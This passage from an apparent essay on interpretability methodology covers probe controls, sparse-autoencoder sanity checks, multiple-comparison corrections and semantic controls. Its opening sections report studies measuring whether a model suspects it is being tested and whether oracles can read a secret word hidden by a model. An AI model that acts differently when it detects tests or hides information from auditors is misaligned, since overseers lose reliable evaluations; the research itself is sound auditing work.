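There is no ground truth for whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to measure this suspicion and check whether the measurement changes as expected. For each transcript, they take descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's response. If a grader finds a reference to being tested in any of them, they count the model as aware of the test in that transcript.

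A transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so even small error rates can greatly change the result. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. At 1%, the figure would be about 39%. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing conditions but don't measure the strength of any suspicion in the model, as the researchers stress.

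They tested three predictions on Opus 4.6. First, measured awareness should be higher in evaluations than in ordinary use. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion in its output. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Second, more realistic prompts should lower measured awareness. On eleven evaluations it fell or stayed the same, though several differences were within the noise. Third, steering towards or away from awareness should raise or lower it, and it did on all six evaluations tested in both directions.

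The first two predictions do little to answer Li and colleagues' objection, because both rely on comparisons between different texts. A verbalizer could produce the same pattern by recovering an exam-style question and recognising it as one, even if the target model had no suspicion. In the two coding transcripts, the verbalizer seems to have made this kind of mistake, treating the topic of the text as the model's own suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer given a single activation has less scope for such inferences than a model given the whole transcript.

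Steering is the better check because it changes the internal state while the prompt stays the same. But the steering vector came from prompts stating that the model was being tested, so the verbalizer may be detecting the idea of a test even if the model doesn't believe it is being tested.

The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On the blackmail evaluation, it was lower than the rate of awareness in the model's own output, partly because the 50 randomly sampled tokens rarely fell in the relevant passage. Even descriptions taken right next to that passage did not mention a test.

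### Blind spots and confidence

When a verbalizer doesn't mention something, the omission is hard to interpret, and specialised training can make this harder. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a secret word. For models trained only on the secret-word game and willing to give hints, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word, and to 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret word.

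Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to output it, and the logit lens showed the word's score falling in their later layers. The information had reached these oracles, but they had learned not to output it. One possible reason is that a concept present in every training activation doesn't help an oracle distinguish between training examples.

Oracles also answer when they should express uncertainty. When Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracle for Gemma-2-9B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, it wrote "100" on essentially every trial, although only 22% of its answers were right. The other three oracles' confidence ratings were also useless.

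Two other measures worked better. The first is the share of answers that agree when researchers ask the same question twenty times. For the second, they score every word on a list of candidates and pick the best, which raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%. Many of the wrong free-form answers had been words such as "secret" or "password", which the list excludes.

An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list. Agreement can't reveal an error that the oracle makes every time, but it can still help the auditor decide which answers to check first.

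## Could chance or the measuring tool produce the same result?

Activation oracles give confident answers whether or not they are right. Other tools have a milder version of this problem, because almost any probe, autoencoder or search through features will return something. To judge a result, researchers can run the same procedure on a null model, which is a version of the network or data that no longer contains what the procedure is meant to find. If the score barely changes, the original result is weak evidence.

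### When the probe learns the task itself

Suppose a probe has to tag each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Most words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can identify the word from the activation can memorise each word's usual tag. It will then score well even if the network has no representation of parts of speech.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on those tags. To predict the random tags correctly in new sentences, a probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

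These are their results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 with an older architecture than the transformer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task, but it can memorise much more. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The small difference in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify in the first layer.

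Low selectivity doesn't prove that the property is missing, since a probe that could memorise may not have done so. High selectivity only rules out memorising the thing that received the random labels. The probe could still rely on some other cue, although Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the activation encodes the property.

Researchers also have to assign the random labels to something that recurs. If they give each of a thousand stories its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of unseen stories, however flexible it is. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences, and on a two-way task the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were almost perfect. This comparison rules out luck but is a weak test of memorising. To test a fear probe for memorising, researchers would have to assign the random labels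 by something many stories share, such as the setting.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control. It trains probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by working out position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can learn from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so only position remains informative. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. The margin averaged about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

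Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the probe predicts each batch of labels after training on the earlier batches, and a label to which it gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. With 45 equally likely tags, a blind guess takes about 5.5 bits and a correct prediction made with 97% confidence takes 0.04. If the probe picks up a real pattern, each label soon takes very few bits, but if it memorises random tags, every new word takes about 5.5 bits, so the total is larger even if the final accuracy is high. Researchers also don't have to tune the size of the probe to make it selective.

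*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. This seems right to me, because activations that make words easy to identify will help any probe to memorise. In the paper, a language model supplies the tags itself in response to a prompt, and it got 74.5% of the random tags right, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by selectivity, the gap between those two scores, this would be the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

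### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang also passed ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights. A linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly from its output, almost as many as from ELMo's second layer. The untrained network had learned nothing about grammar from context, but its output still preserved the identity of each word.

Sparse autoencoders can give a similar result. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies, they drew each weight table from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the trained table. A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, the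 researchers highlighted tokens in a passage and had a language model use the label to judge whether those were the tokens that activated the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest, the random networks did noticeably worse. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave a word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the labelling procedure detects regularities, but it doesn't show that the network learned them.

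A random network can preserve regularities because of how multiplication works. If the input vectors are sums of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

Only the directions have changed, so an autoencoder can still find the strengths $z$. The non-linear steps complicate this, and in toy experiments untrained networks even made unstructured input look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this effect or the preservation of existing structure matters more in transformers.

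Features in the trained and random networks did respond to different things. A feature in a random network that responds to the word "Tuesday" can have an excellent label, because "the word Tuesday" is accurate. Heap and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the tokens that activated each feature, which is zero bits for a single token and three bits for eight equally frequent tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random ones. The researchers conclude that a high average labelling score is not enough to show that autoencoders have found something in trained networks, but they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing there.

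Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when an autoencoder is retrained. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in no more than 5%. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though labelling scores could remain high.

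However, a feature that fails to recur isn't necessarily noise. Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of activation space in every run. If a network uses a plane in that space, one autoencoder may describe it with directions at 0 and 120 degrees and another with directions at 60 and 180 degrees. No direction in one pair has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the other, so neither pair recurs even though both span the same plane. A researcher who labels one such direction should expect a different direction in the next run.

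### Do random directions work as well?

Researchers can use a network with random weights to test whether training the network matters. They can also keep the trained network unchanged and test whether it matters which directions the autoencoder finds.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial data. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions (the true features) in a 100-dimensional space. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features occurred much more often than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, though they explained about 71% of the variance.

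These two numbers are compatible because most of the recovered features were among the most frequent, and in this set-up the most frequent 8% account for roughly 55% of all occurrences. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild much of the data while missing nearly every rare feature, which is a concern for anyone looking for concepts that a model rarely represents. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the features. It recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common, so at least that version of the problem was solvable.

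Nobody knows the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with handicapped ones. They tested whether labels predicted when features were active (labelling), whether the single best feature could identify a property such as a person's profession (probing), and whether swapping feature values could change one fact without disturbing others (editing). For example, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The best handicapped version scored 0.87 on labelling, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing.

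Those comparisons take whichever handicapped version did best on each test. The full scores for one design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are less even:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

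The handicapped versions are also only partly random. In the two versions with random directions, training still adjusts the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. Labels describe when a feature is active, so a good label in these versions may reflect something the encoder learned. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for labelling.

"Near a random start" meant a cosine of at least 0.8, which leaves a surprising amount of room. If $r$ is the random start and $c$ is a meaningful direction perpendicular to it, the direction

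$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c$$

satisfies the rule and has a cosine of 0.6 with $c$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any of the random starts, but a direction can be useful without being that close. The score for editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 when they tightened the limit to 0.95, although probing changed little.

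Whether the remaining gaps are real depends on how noisy the tests are. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one unchanged autoencoder five times and calculated that a difference is unlikely to be noise if it exceeds 0.016 for labelling or 0.035 for single-feature probing. The 0.03 gap in labelling is therefore probably real, while the 0.03 gap in probing could be noise. But across all their models and designs, Korznikov and colleagues found that fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the random baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, so it is an overstatement to say that the baselines matched them.

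Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of current evaluation rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. The scores are averages over many features, so they don't show that any particular feature is spurious. The findings do little to weaken the case for a feature that has passed its own tests on new texts and under intervention, but they remove most of the support for one whose only evidence is that it came from an autoencoder with good scores.

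### Ten lucky features in ten thousand

Random directions do well at single-feature probing partly because there are so many of them. Each Gemma autoencoder had 73,728 features, and some of those will correlate with almost any property by chance.

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 features and wants to know which are more active in transcripts of safety tests than in ordinary conversations. The researcher uses a statistical test with a false-positive rate of 0.001, which sounds strict. If no feature has anything to do with safety tests, the expected number that pass is

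$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$$

Suppose a search tests enough features that about ten would pass by chance. An automatic labeller will supply a description for all ten. If 12 features pass, most are probably luck, but if 200 pass, only about 5% are. The number of features searched is therefore as important as the number that pass. Because features overlap, those that pass by chance tend to come in groups, so one search might produce none and another forty.

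The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 10,000 features, keeping the chance of even one false find below 5% means each feature needs a p-value below $0.05/10{,}000 = 0.000005$. This can miss real but weak features. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false finds among the features that pass.

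Searching through many features also exaggerates the size of an effect. With 200 transcripts and 10,000 independent features that have no real connection to safety tests, the best feature will typically have a correlation of about 0.27 with the label, but its expected correlation on new transcripts is zero. Researchers can therefore choose features on one set of transcripts and test them on another. If they retested the ten features that passed by chance, an average of 0.01 features would pass again.

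The second set has to stay unused until the choice is final. When counting tests, researchers should include every combination of options they try, not only the features. Someone who tries 30 layers, five token positions and four lists of suspicious words has run 600 analyses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 30 of them would pass by chance even if there were no real effect.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies a strict version of this idea to single weights in models whose weights are mostly zero. An interpretation counts only if its average score over ten held-out portions of text reliably exceeds a fixed threshold and lies outside the range expected of uninterpretable weights. Roughly a quarter of the weights that strongly affect the model's predictions passed.

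### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability researchers need to correct for multiple tests, but that this isn't enough. They ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the sentence was positive. Several correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove these, as it would in the salmon study.

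It would not remove a strong result that an untrained network also produces. For such cases they propose repeating the entire analysis on $B$ randomised networks and computing

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

If three of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomised networks are enough to bring $\hat p$ below 0.05, but only if none of them matches the trained one.

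Researchers trained sentiment probes on BERT and on 100 randomised copies. The probes did far better than chance on every layer of the trained model, but none of those layers differed significantly from the random copies. Beating chance is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned anything, since sentiment words remain readable after passing through random layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its later layers were starting to outperform the random ones and the test used only 1,000 sentences.

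A test on place names separates what was already in the input from what the layers added. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the initial word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with about 38% after the vectors passed through randomised layers. Probes on the trained layers explained slightly more than probes on the randomised ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. So the model's layers add some information about location, but much of what the probes find was already in the word vectors.

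Several incompatible explanations can fit the same data, and all of them may outperform every null model. Méloux and colleagues give a small example in which a network copies its input $X$ to two places, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A researcher whose explanation includes only $A$ gets perfect predictions and may conclude that $A$ is the mechanism. Another researcher could conclude the same about $B$. More data of this kind won't resolve the disagreement, but interventions will. When the input is 0, setting either $A$ or $B$ alone to 1 changes the output, which rules out both explanations because each omits a place that affects the output.

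They don't expect exploratory work to meet these standards, since its purpose is to suggest hypotheses. That is reasonable as long as people who cite the findings still treat them as hypotheses.

### Choosing a null model

A useful null model removes what the claim is about and keeps as much of the rest as possible:

| Doubt | Null model | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised words or positions | Random labels attached to those words or positions | Reliance on some other cue |
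| The probe's score is luck | Labels shuffled among examples | Reliance on any cue that goes with the real labels |
| Training the network made no difference | The same analysis on random weights | A learned feature with the wrong label |
| Any set of directions would do | Random directions with the spread of real activations | A meaningful direction that the model doesn't use |
| The best of many candidates won by luck | Selection on some texts, testing on others | A cue that both sets of texts share |

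The choice of random baseline matters. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, random directions that matched the spread of real activations explained 57% of the variance, while directions drawn evenly from the whole space explained 43%, which makes the second baseline too easy to beat. Randomly rotating all the activations is a simple way to test a claim that single neurons are special, because it mixes the neurons together. It is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, since the probe's weights can be rotated to match and the score will be exactly the same.

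Researchers can randomise all of a model's weights, including the word vectors, to test whether training mattered at all. For a claim about what the model computes from a sentence, the better comparison keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the layers, which tests whether the trained layers added anything.

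## Is the network tracking meaning, or only words and grammar?

If a probe relies on a cue that appears in both its training texts and the new texts, testing it on the new texts won't reveal that reliance. For a fear probe, the most likely such cue is the word "afraid".

Suppose every frightening text in a collection contains "afraid" and no other text does. Let $F$ be 1 if a text involves fear and 0 if not, let $W$ be 1 if it contains the word and 0 if not, and suppose a probe's score is

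$$s = aF + bW$$

Since $F$ and $W$ are equal in every text, the score is always $(a+b)F$, so the data can't show whether the probe relies on the fear, the word or some of each. More texts of the same kind would not help, but frightening texts that lack the word would, such as a story about a lock turning in an empty house. So would texts that have the word but no fear, such as "I'm afraid we're out of milk". A probe for fear scores the first kind 1 and the second kind 0, and a probe for the word gives the opposite scores.

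Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, points out that the collections researchers commonly use to study emotion in language models all name the emotion in the text. A state that they label "anger" could therefore be a state for the word "furious". (Sofroniew and colleagues avoided the problem in one test by changing only the dose of a painkiller.)

### Emotions without emotion words

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 192 short scenes that each evoke one of eight emotions without naming it or using a synonym. Each scene has a neutral twin of about the same length, with the same characters and objects. In one scene meant to evoke rage, a man finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. In the twin, the fund has grown by four per cent and the brother co-signed the account. The collection also includes 48 milder scenes and 48 vivid but unemotional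 descriptions, such as a lathe machining brass, for a total of 480 texts.

A ready-made emotion classifier identified the intended emotion in only 5.2% of the keyword-free scenes, compared with 82.5% of texts that contained emotion words. It tended to label everything as disgust rather than guess randomly among its seven labels, which would have been right 14.3% of the time. It did rate the scenes as more emotional than their matched counterparts.

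The scenes still contain words that go with bad events, such as "died", "death" and "wrong", and a standard list of positive and negative words can tell the scenes from their twins better than chance. A probe could rely on such words rather than on the meaning of the story. Keeman's design rules out emotion keywords, as intended, but not vocabulary in general. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order, would be a harder baseline if trained on the scenes themselves.

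The language model results come from an earlier, smaller set of 96 scenes and 96 neutral texts. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) trained linear probes on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The scores are AUCs. With two groups, the AUC is the chance that a random emotional text scores higher than a random neutral one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that separated emotional from neutral text scored at least 0.999 in all six models. Probes for which of the eight emotions a text evoked scored 0.999 or 1.000 when the texts had keywords and between 0.933 and 0.989 when they didn't, with the largest drops in the smallest models.

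So the probes can't have been relying on emotion words alone. They weren't just detecting vivid writing either, because a probe gave 24 detailed but unemotional narratives an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the scenes. But the simpler probe reached its highest score by layer 3 of 32 in one model. Three layers are enough to gather words like "died" from a scene, but probably too few to work out much of what happened in it. Running the same probes on a network with random layers, as in the place-name test, would show how much of the score depends on trained processing.

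The transfer results are harder to explain by vocabulary. Probes trained on texts with emotion words scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the scenes without them, and probes trained on those scenes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts. The two sets share no emotion keywords, though they may share some words for situations.

Wording still had a large effect on the distances between activations. In four of the six models, activations clustered more by whether a text came from the keyword-rich or keyword-free set than by emotion. In those models, a researcher who labelled a new activation by its nearest neighbours could easily be matching writing style rather than emotion, even though a linear probe can identify the emotion from the same activations.

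### Nonsense words in the same grammar

Another way to separate the explanations is to keep a text's grammar and replace its words. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* with a direction for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is). They wrote nine stories, one for each of eight emotions and one neutral, and had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times. They averaged Qwen3-4B's activations over each story's paraphrases and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. This direction separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUC of 0.832, although they had used no reviews to build it.

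They then replaced all the content words in the stories with made-up ones, so that "You open the fridge" might become "You blick the dorp", and rebuilt the direction. The AUC fell to about 0.52, close to the 0.51 they got from random directions.

The direction collapsed when made-up words replaced real ones, which is good evidence that the grammar and layout of the stories did not create it. But made-up words remove both vocabulary and meaning, so the test can't separate the two. A direction that only recorded whether a text contained pleasant or unpleasant words would also have collapsed. Radwan and colleagues call this their most decisive control and conclude that the signal lies in semantic content, which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports.

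Their original result is better evidence on that point. None of the nine stories names its emotion. The fear story describes footsteps and broken streetlights, and the disgust story describes mouldy leftovers. Such stories share little vocabulary with film reviews, so a direction built from them probably isn't a detector for a handful of words. However, the paraphrases may have added some emotion words, since the paraphrasing model had instructions to preserve all the emotional content.

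### The same meaning in other words

Researchers can also hold the meaning fixed. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared matches in grammar with matches in meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also collected paraphrases of the original sentences and translations into six languages.

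To compare two sets of matched sentences, they took each sentence's nearest neighbour in one set and looked up how near the matching sentence was in the other. If its average rank among $N$ sentences is $r$, their measure comes to

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{2r}{N}$$

The score is 0 if the two sets are unrelated and close to 1 if neighbours in one set are also neighbours in the other. With 2,000 sentences, an average rank of 300 gives a score of 0.7.

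Sentences that shared only their grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers kept the last six tokens in order, and above 0.4 when they averaged the tokens. Two activations can therefore be close to each other because both sentences have an adjective as the second word. Paraphrases scored low in the first layers, then rose to high values in the middle layers and stayed there almost to the end, as one would expect if the model gradually replaces a record of the words with something closer to their meaning.

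Acevedo and colleagues then averaged the activations of the translations and removed the resulting direction from the English sentence's activations. Because the six translations share few words with the English or with each other, the average should mostly represent their shared meaning. Removing it reduced the similarity between paraphrases but barely changed the similarity between sentences with the same grammar. Removing the average of sentences with the same grammar had a larger effect on the similarity between paraphrases. The model therefore separates meaning from grammar to some extent, but not symmetrically. Some of the effect on grammatical similarity was also not specific to the sentence's own grammar, because removing the average for a different grammatical pattern reduced it too, especially in the middle layers when the tokens were kept in order.

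Paraphrases and translations share a topic as well as a meaning. "The dog bit the man" and its Spanish translation are both about dogs, men and biting, but so is "The man bit the dog". If a network's internal states are more similar for paraphrases than for sentences about other things, those states could represent only the topic and not who did what to whom.

### What the text alone predicts

A probe's score is easier to interpret alongside the score of a classifier given only the text. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for requests to an AI assistant. Before the model answers, the probes predict whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. A request counts as correctly classified only if all three predictions are right, so guessing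 would score 12.5%.

They tested ordinary requests and 220 requests with misleading wording. One of these says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking something up, but the answer is in the request. These are the percentages correct for Llama 3.1 8B and for three classifiers that had no access to its activations:

| Classifier | Ordinary wording | Misleading wording |
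|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's activations | 94 | 60 |
| Bag of words | 83 | 39 |
| Sequences of words and characters | 86 | 36 |
| Sentence embeddings from a separate model | 84 | 37 |

On ordinary requests, the probe scores 94%, which is 11 points higher than the bag of words. Most of that score can therefore be achieved from vocabulary alone, and a paper that reported only the 94% would be very misleading about how much the activations contributed. The 11-point gain is real, but it could come merely from recognising synonyms that were missing from the training requests.

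With misleading wording, the probe's lead over the bag of words grows to 22 points. The cues that the bag of words learned now often point to the wrong answer, so the probe must be using something else on at least some of the requests. This comparison is the one that supports a claim about meaning. But the probe's own score also falls from 94% to 60%, which suggests that it too had relied partly on surface cues. Some of the fall may instead be because the misleading requests, which language models wrote and screened, differ from the training requests in style or difficulty. The other three models that Choo and colleagues tested gave similar results, with the probes scoring 58% to 62% on misleading wording.

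On the requests designed to mislead about a particular question, the probe was right 97% of the time about changing the world, 73% about outside information and 67% about processing. It did best on the property that the researchers had defined by the wording. The label for changing the world depends on explicit verbs, so "Find a hotel" counts as no change even if the user obviously wants to book one, and "verify availability and book" counts as a change.

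Beating these baselines shows that the information is easier to extract from the activations than from the text with these particular classifiers. It doesn't show that the activations contain information the text lacks, because the text is the model's only input. A stronger text classifier might close the gap. Llama itself, shown four examples and asked to classify the ordinary requests in words, got 68% right. That is well below the probe's accuracy, but the probe had learned from 1,600 labelled examples.

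### Syntax probes and their shortcuts

Researchers who look for grammar have the reverse problem, because words and their positions can give away the structure of a sentence. The usual tool is the structural probe. It looks for a table of weights $B$ such that, for any two words $i$ and $j$ in a sentence,

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between the two words in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the subject "mouse" is one link from "moves" and "cat" is two links away, even though "cat" is right next to the verb.

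A probe could connect "mouse" and "moves" just because mice move. Replacing the words with nonsense, as in "The dorp by the fleem snigs", removes that clue but keeps the grammar. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Maudslay and Cotterell, which found that syntax probes do not generalise to sentences of this kind. That suggests the probes had relied partly on familiar words. But the language models may also handle such sentences poorly. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles, notes that models often do worse on agreement and similar tasks when the words are rare or made up.

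Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a word's predictability made little difference to their probes' accuracy, which they think suggests that the probes should cope fairly well with nonsensical sentences. The two findings are compatible, because an unexpected word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech, while a made-up word has neither. Position mattered much more than predictability. When adverbs were inserted between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", accuracy for the link between them fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 once they were three words apart. The probes also did worse on deeply nested sentences. They still recovered grammatical links far better than the raw activations did, so position can't explain all of their success.

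Even a probe that reads grammar may reveal little about how well a model uses it. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models and tested whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. If the probes measured the knowledge the models rely on, models with better probe scores should have preferred the grammatical sentence more often. Across the full test, no probe's score significantly predicted the models' accuracy. With 32 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.35 to pass the usual threshold for significance, so the study could have missed a weak relationship.

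The researchers tested 13 grammatical phenomena separately and found a significant correlation for only one, the agreement of words such as "themselves" with their subjects. Even that may be spurious, because a control probe that had learned word similarities instead of grammar could also correlate strongly with a test of word forms. For individual sentences in some of the hardest tests, they also compared whether the probe found the relevant link, such as subject to verb, with whether the model chose the right sentence. The two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time.

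These results make most of the literature less informative than it looks. Graichen and colleagues count 147 studies that use probes, of which 85% report recovering syntax, but only 19% of the articles in their review intervene on the model. Most of the evidence therefore shows that grammar can be decoded from a model's internal states, not that the model uses it.

### Changing what the symbols mean

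In a programming language, it is easy to change what an instruction means and leave everything else alone, which nobody can do with a word like "afraid" in English text. Jin and Rinard (2023) used this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 short programs for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The language has five instructions: move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. Before each program, the model saw five pairs of grids showing the state before and after running it, but never the grids in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

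Jin and Rinard then probed the model's activations as it wrote programs. After each instruction, the probe had to predict which way the robot would be facing, how far it would be from its starting point, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. A linear probe reached 63.2%, and a probe with two hidden layers reached 82.3%. In the second half of training, these scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

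A sceptic can explain this without assuming that the network represents the robot. The activations might contain the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far. Because the probe is trained on the right answers, it could then learn to run the program itself. Hewitt and Liang's random labels can't test this explanation, because they would also destroy the regular way each instruction changes the state, and any probe would fail.

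So Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations exactly as they were and changed what the instructions meant. In the "flip" version, left and right turns trade places. In the "adversarial" version, all five instructions get new meanings. "Turn right" now moves the robot forward, for example, and "move" turns it left. They worked out where the robot would be under the new rules and trained new probes to predict that from the old activations. For a robot that starts facing north in open space, the program "turn right, move" has these results:

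| Rules | After "turn right" | After "move" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Facing east | One square east, facing east |
| Flip | Facing west | One square west, facing west |
| Adversarial | One square north, facing north | One square north, facing west |

If the activations hold only a list of instructions, a probe should learn one set of rules about as easily as another. If they hold the robot's actual position and direction, the new probes should do worse, because they must translate from the original state. These are the scores for the current state, in per cent:

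| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The probes scored higher under the original rules every time. Their scores dropped less with the flip version, as expected if the probe is translating, because without obstacles the new path is a mirror image of the old one. The largest probe's score dropped least, presumably because it can do more of the computation itself. During training, the linear probe's score under the original rules rose with the model's ability to write correct programs ($R^2 = 0.90$), while its score under the adversarial rules showed almost no relationship to that ability ($R^2 = 0.004$).

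The control also caught a false positive. At one point early in training, the model wrote the same program for every task, one instruction repeated nine times. The probes appeared to do well because there was so little to learn. They did equally well under the flipped rules, so their performance was not evidence that the model was tracking meaning.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Under the original rules, the marker instructions leave the robot where it is, but under the adversarial rules every instruction turns or moves it. That may be harder to learn, so part of the larger drop may have nothing to do with meaning. The flip version is the fairer comparison, and its drops are only 1.7 to 5.9 points. The prompt also includes the finished grids, which fit only the original rules. If the activations hold a copy of a finished grid, it could help a probe guess the original states, especially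 near the end of a program, but not the flipped ones.

Even so, the result is better evidence of semantic content than high accuracy alone, because the scores differed, and they would have been equal if the sceptic's explanation were right. The model was small, and its programming language had exact meanings and no loops or conditions. The result suggests that predicting the next token can lead a network to represent what a program does, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary language.

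### A matter of degree

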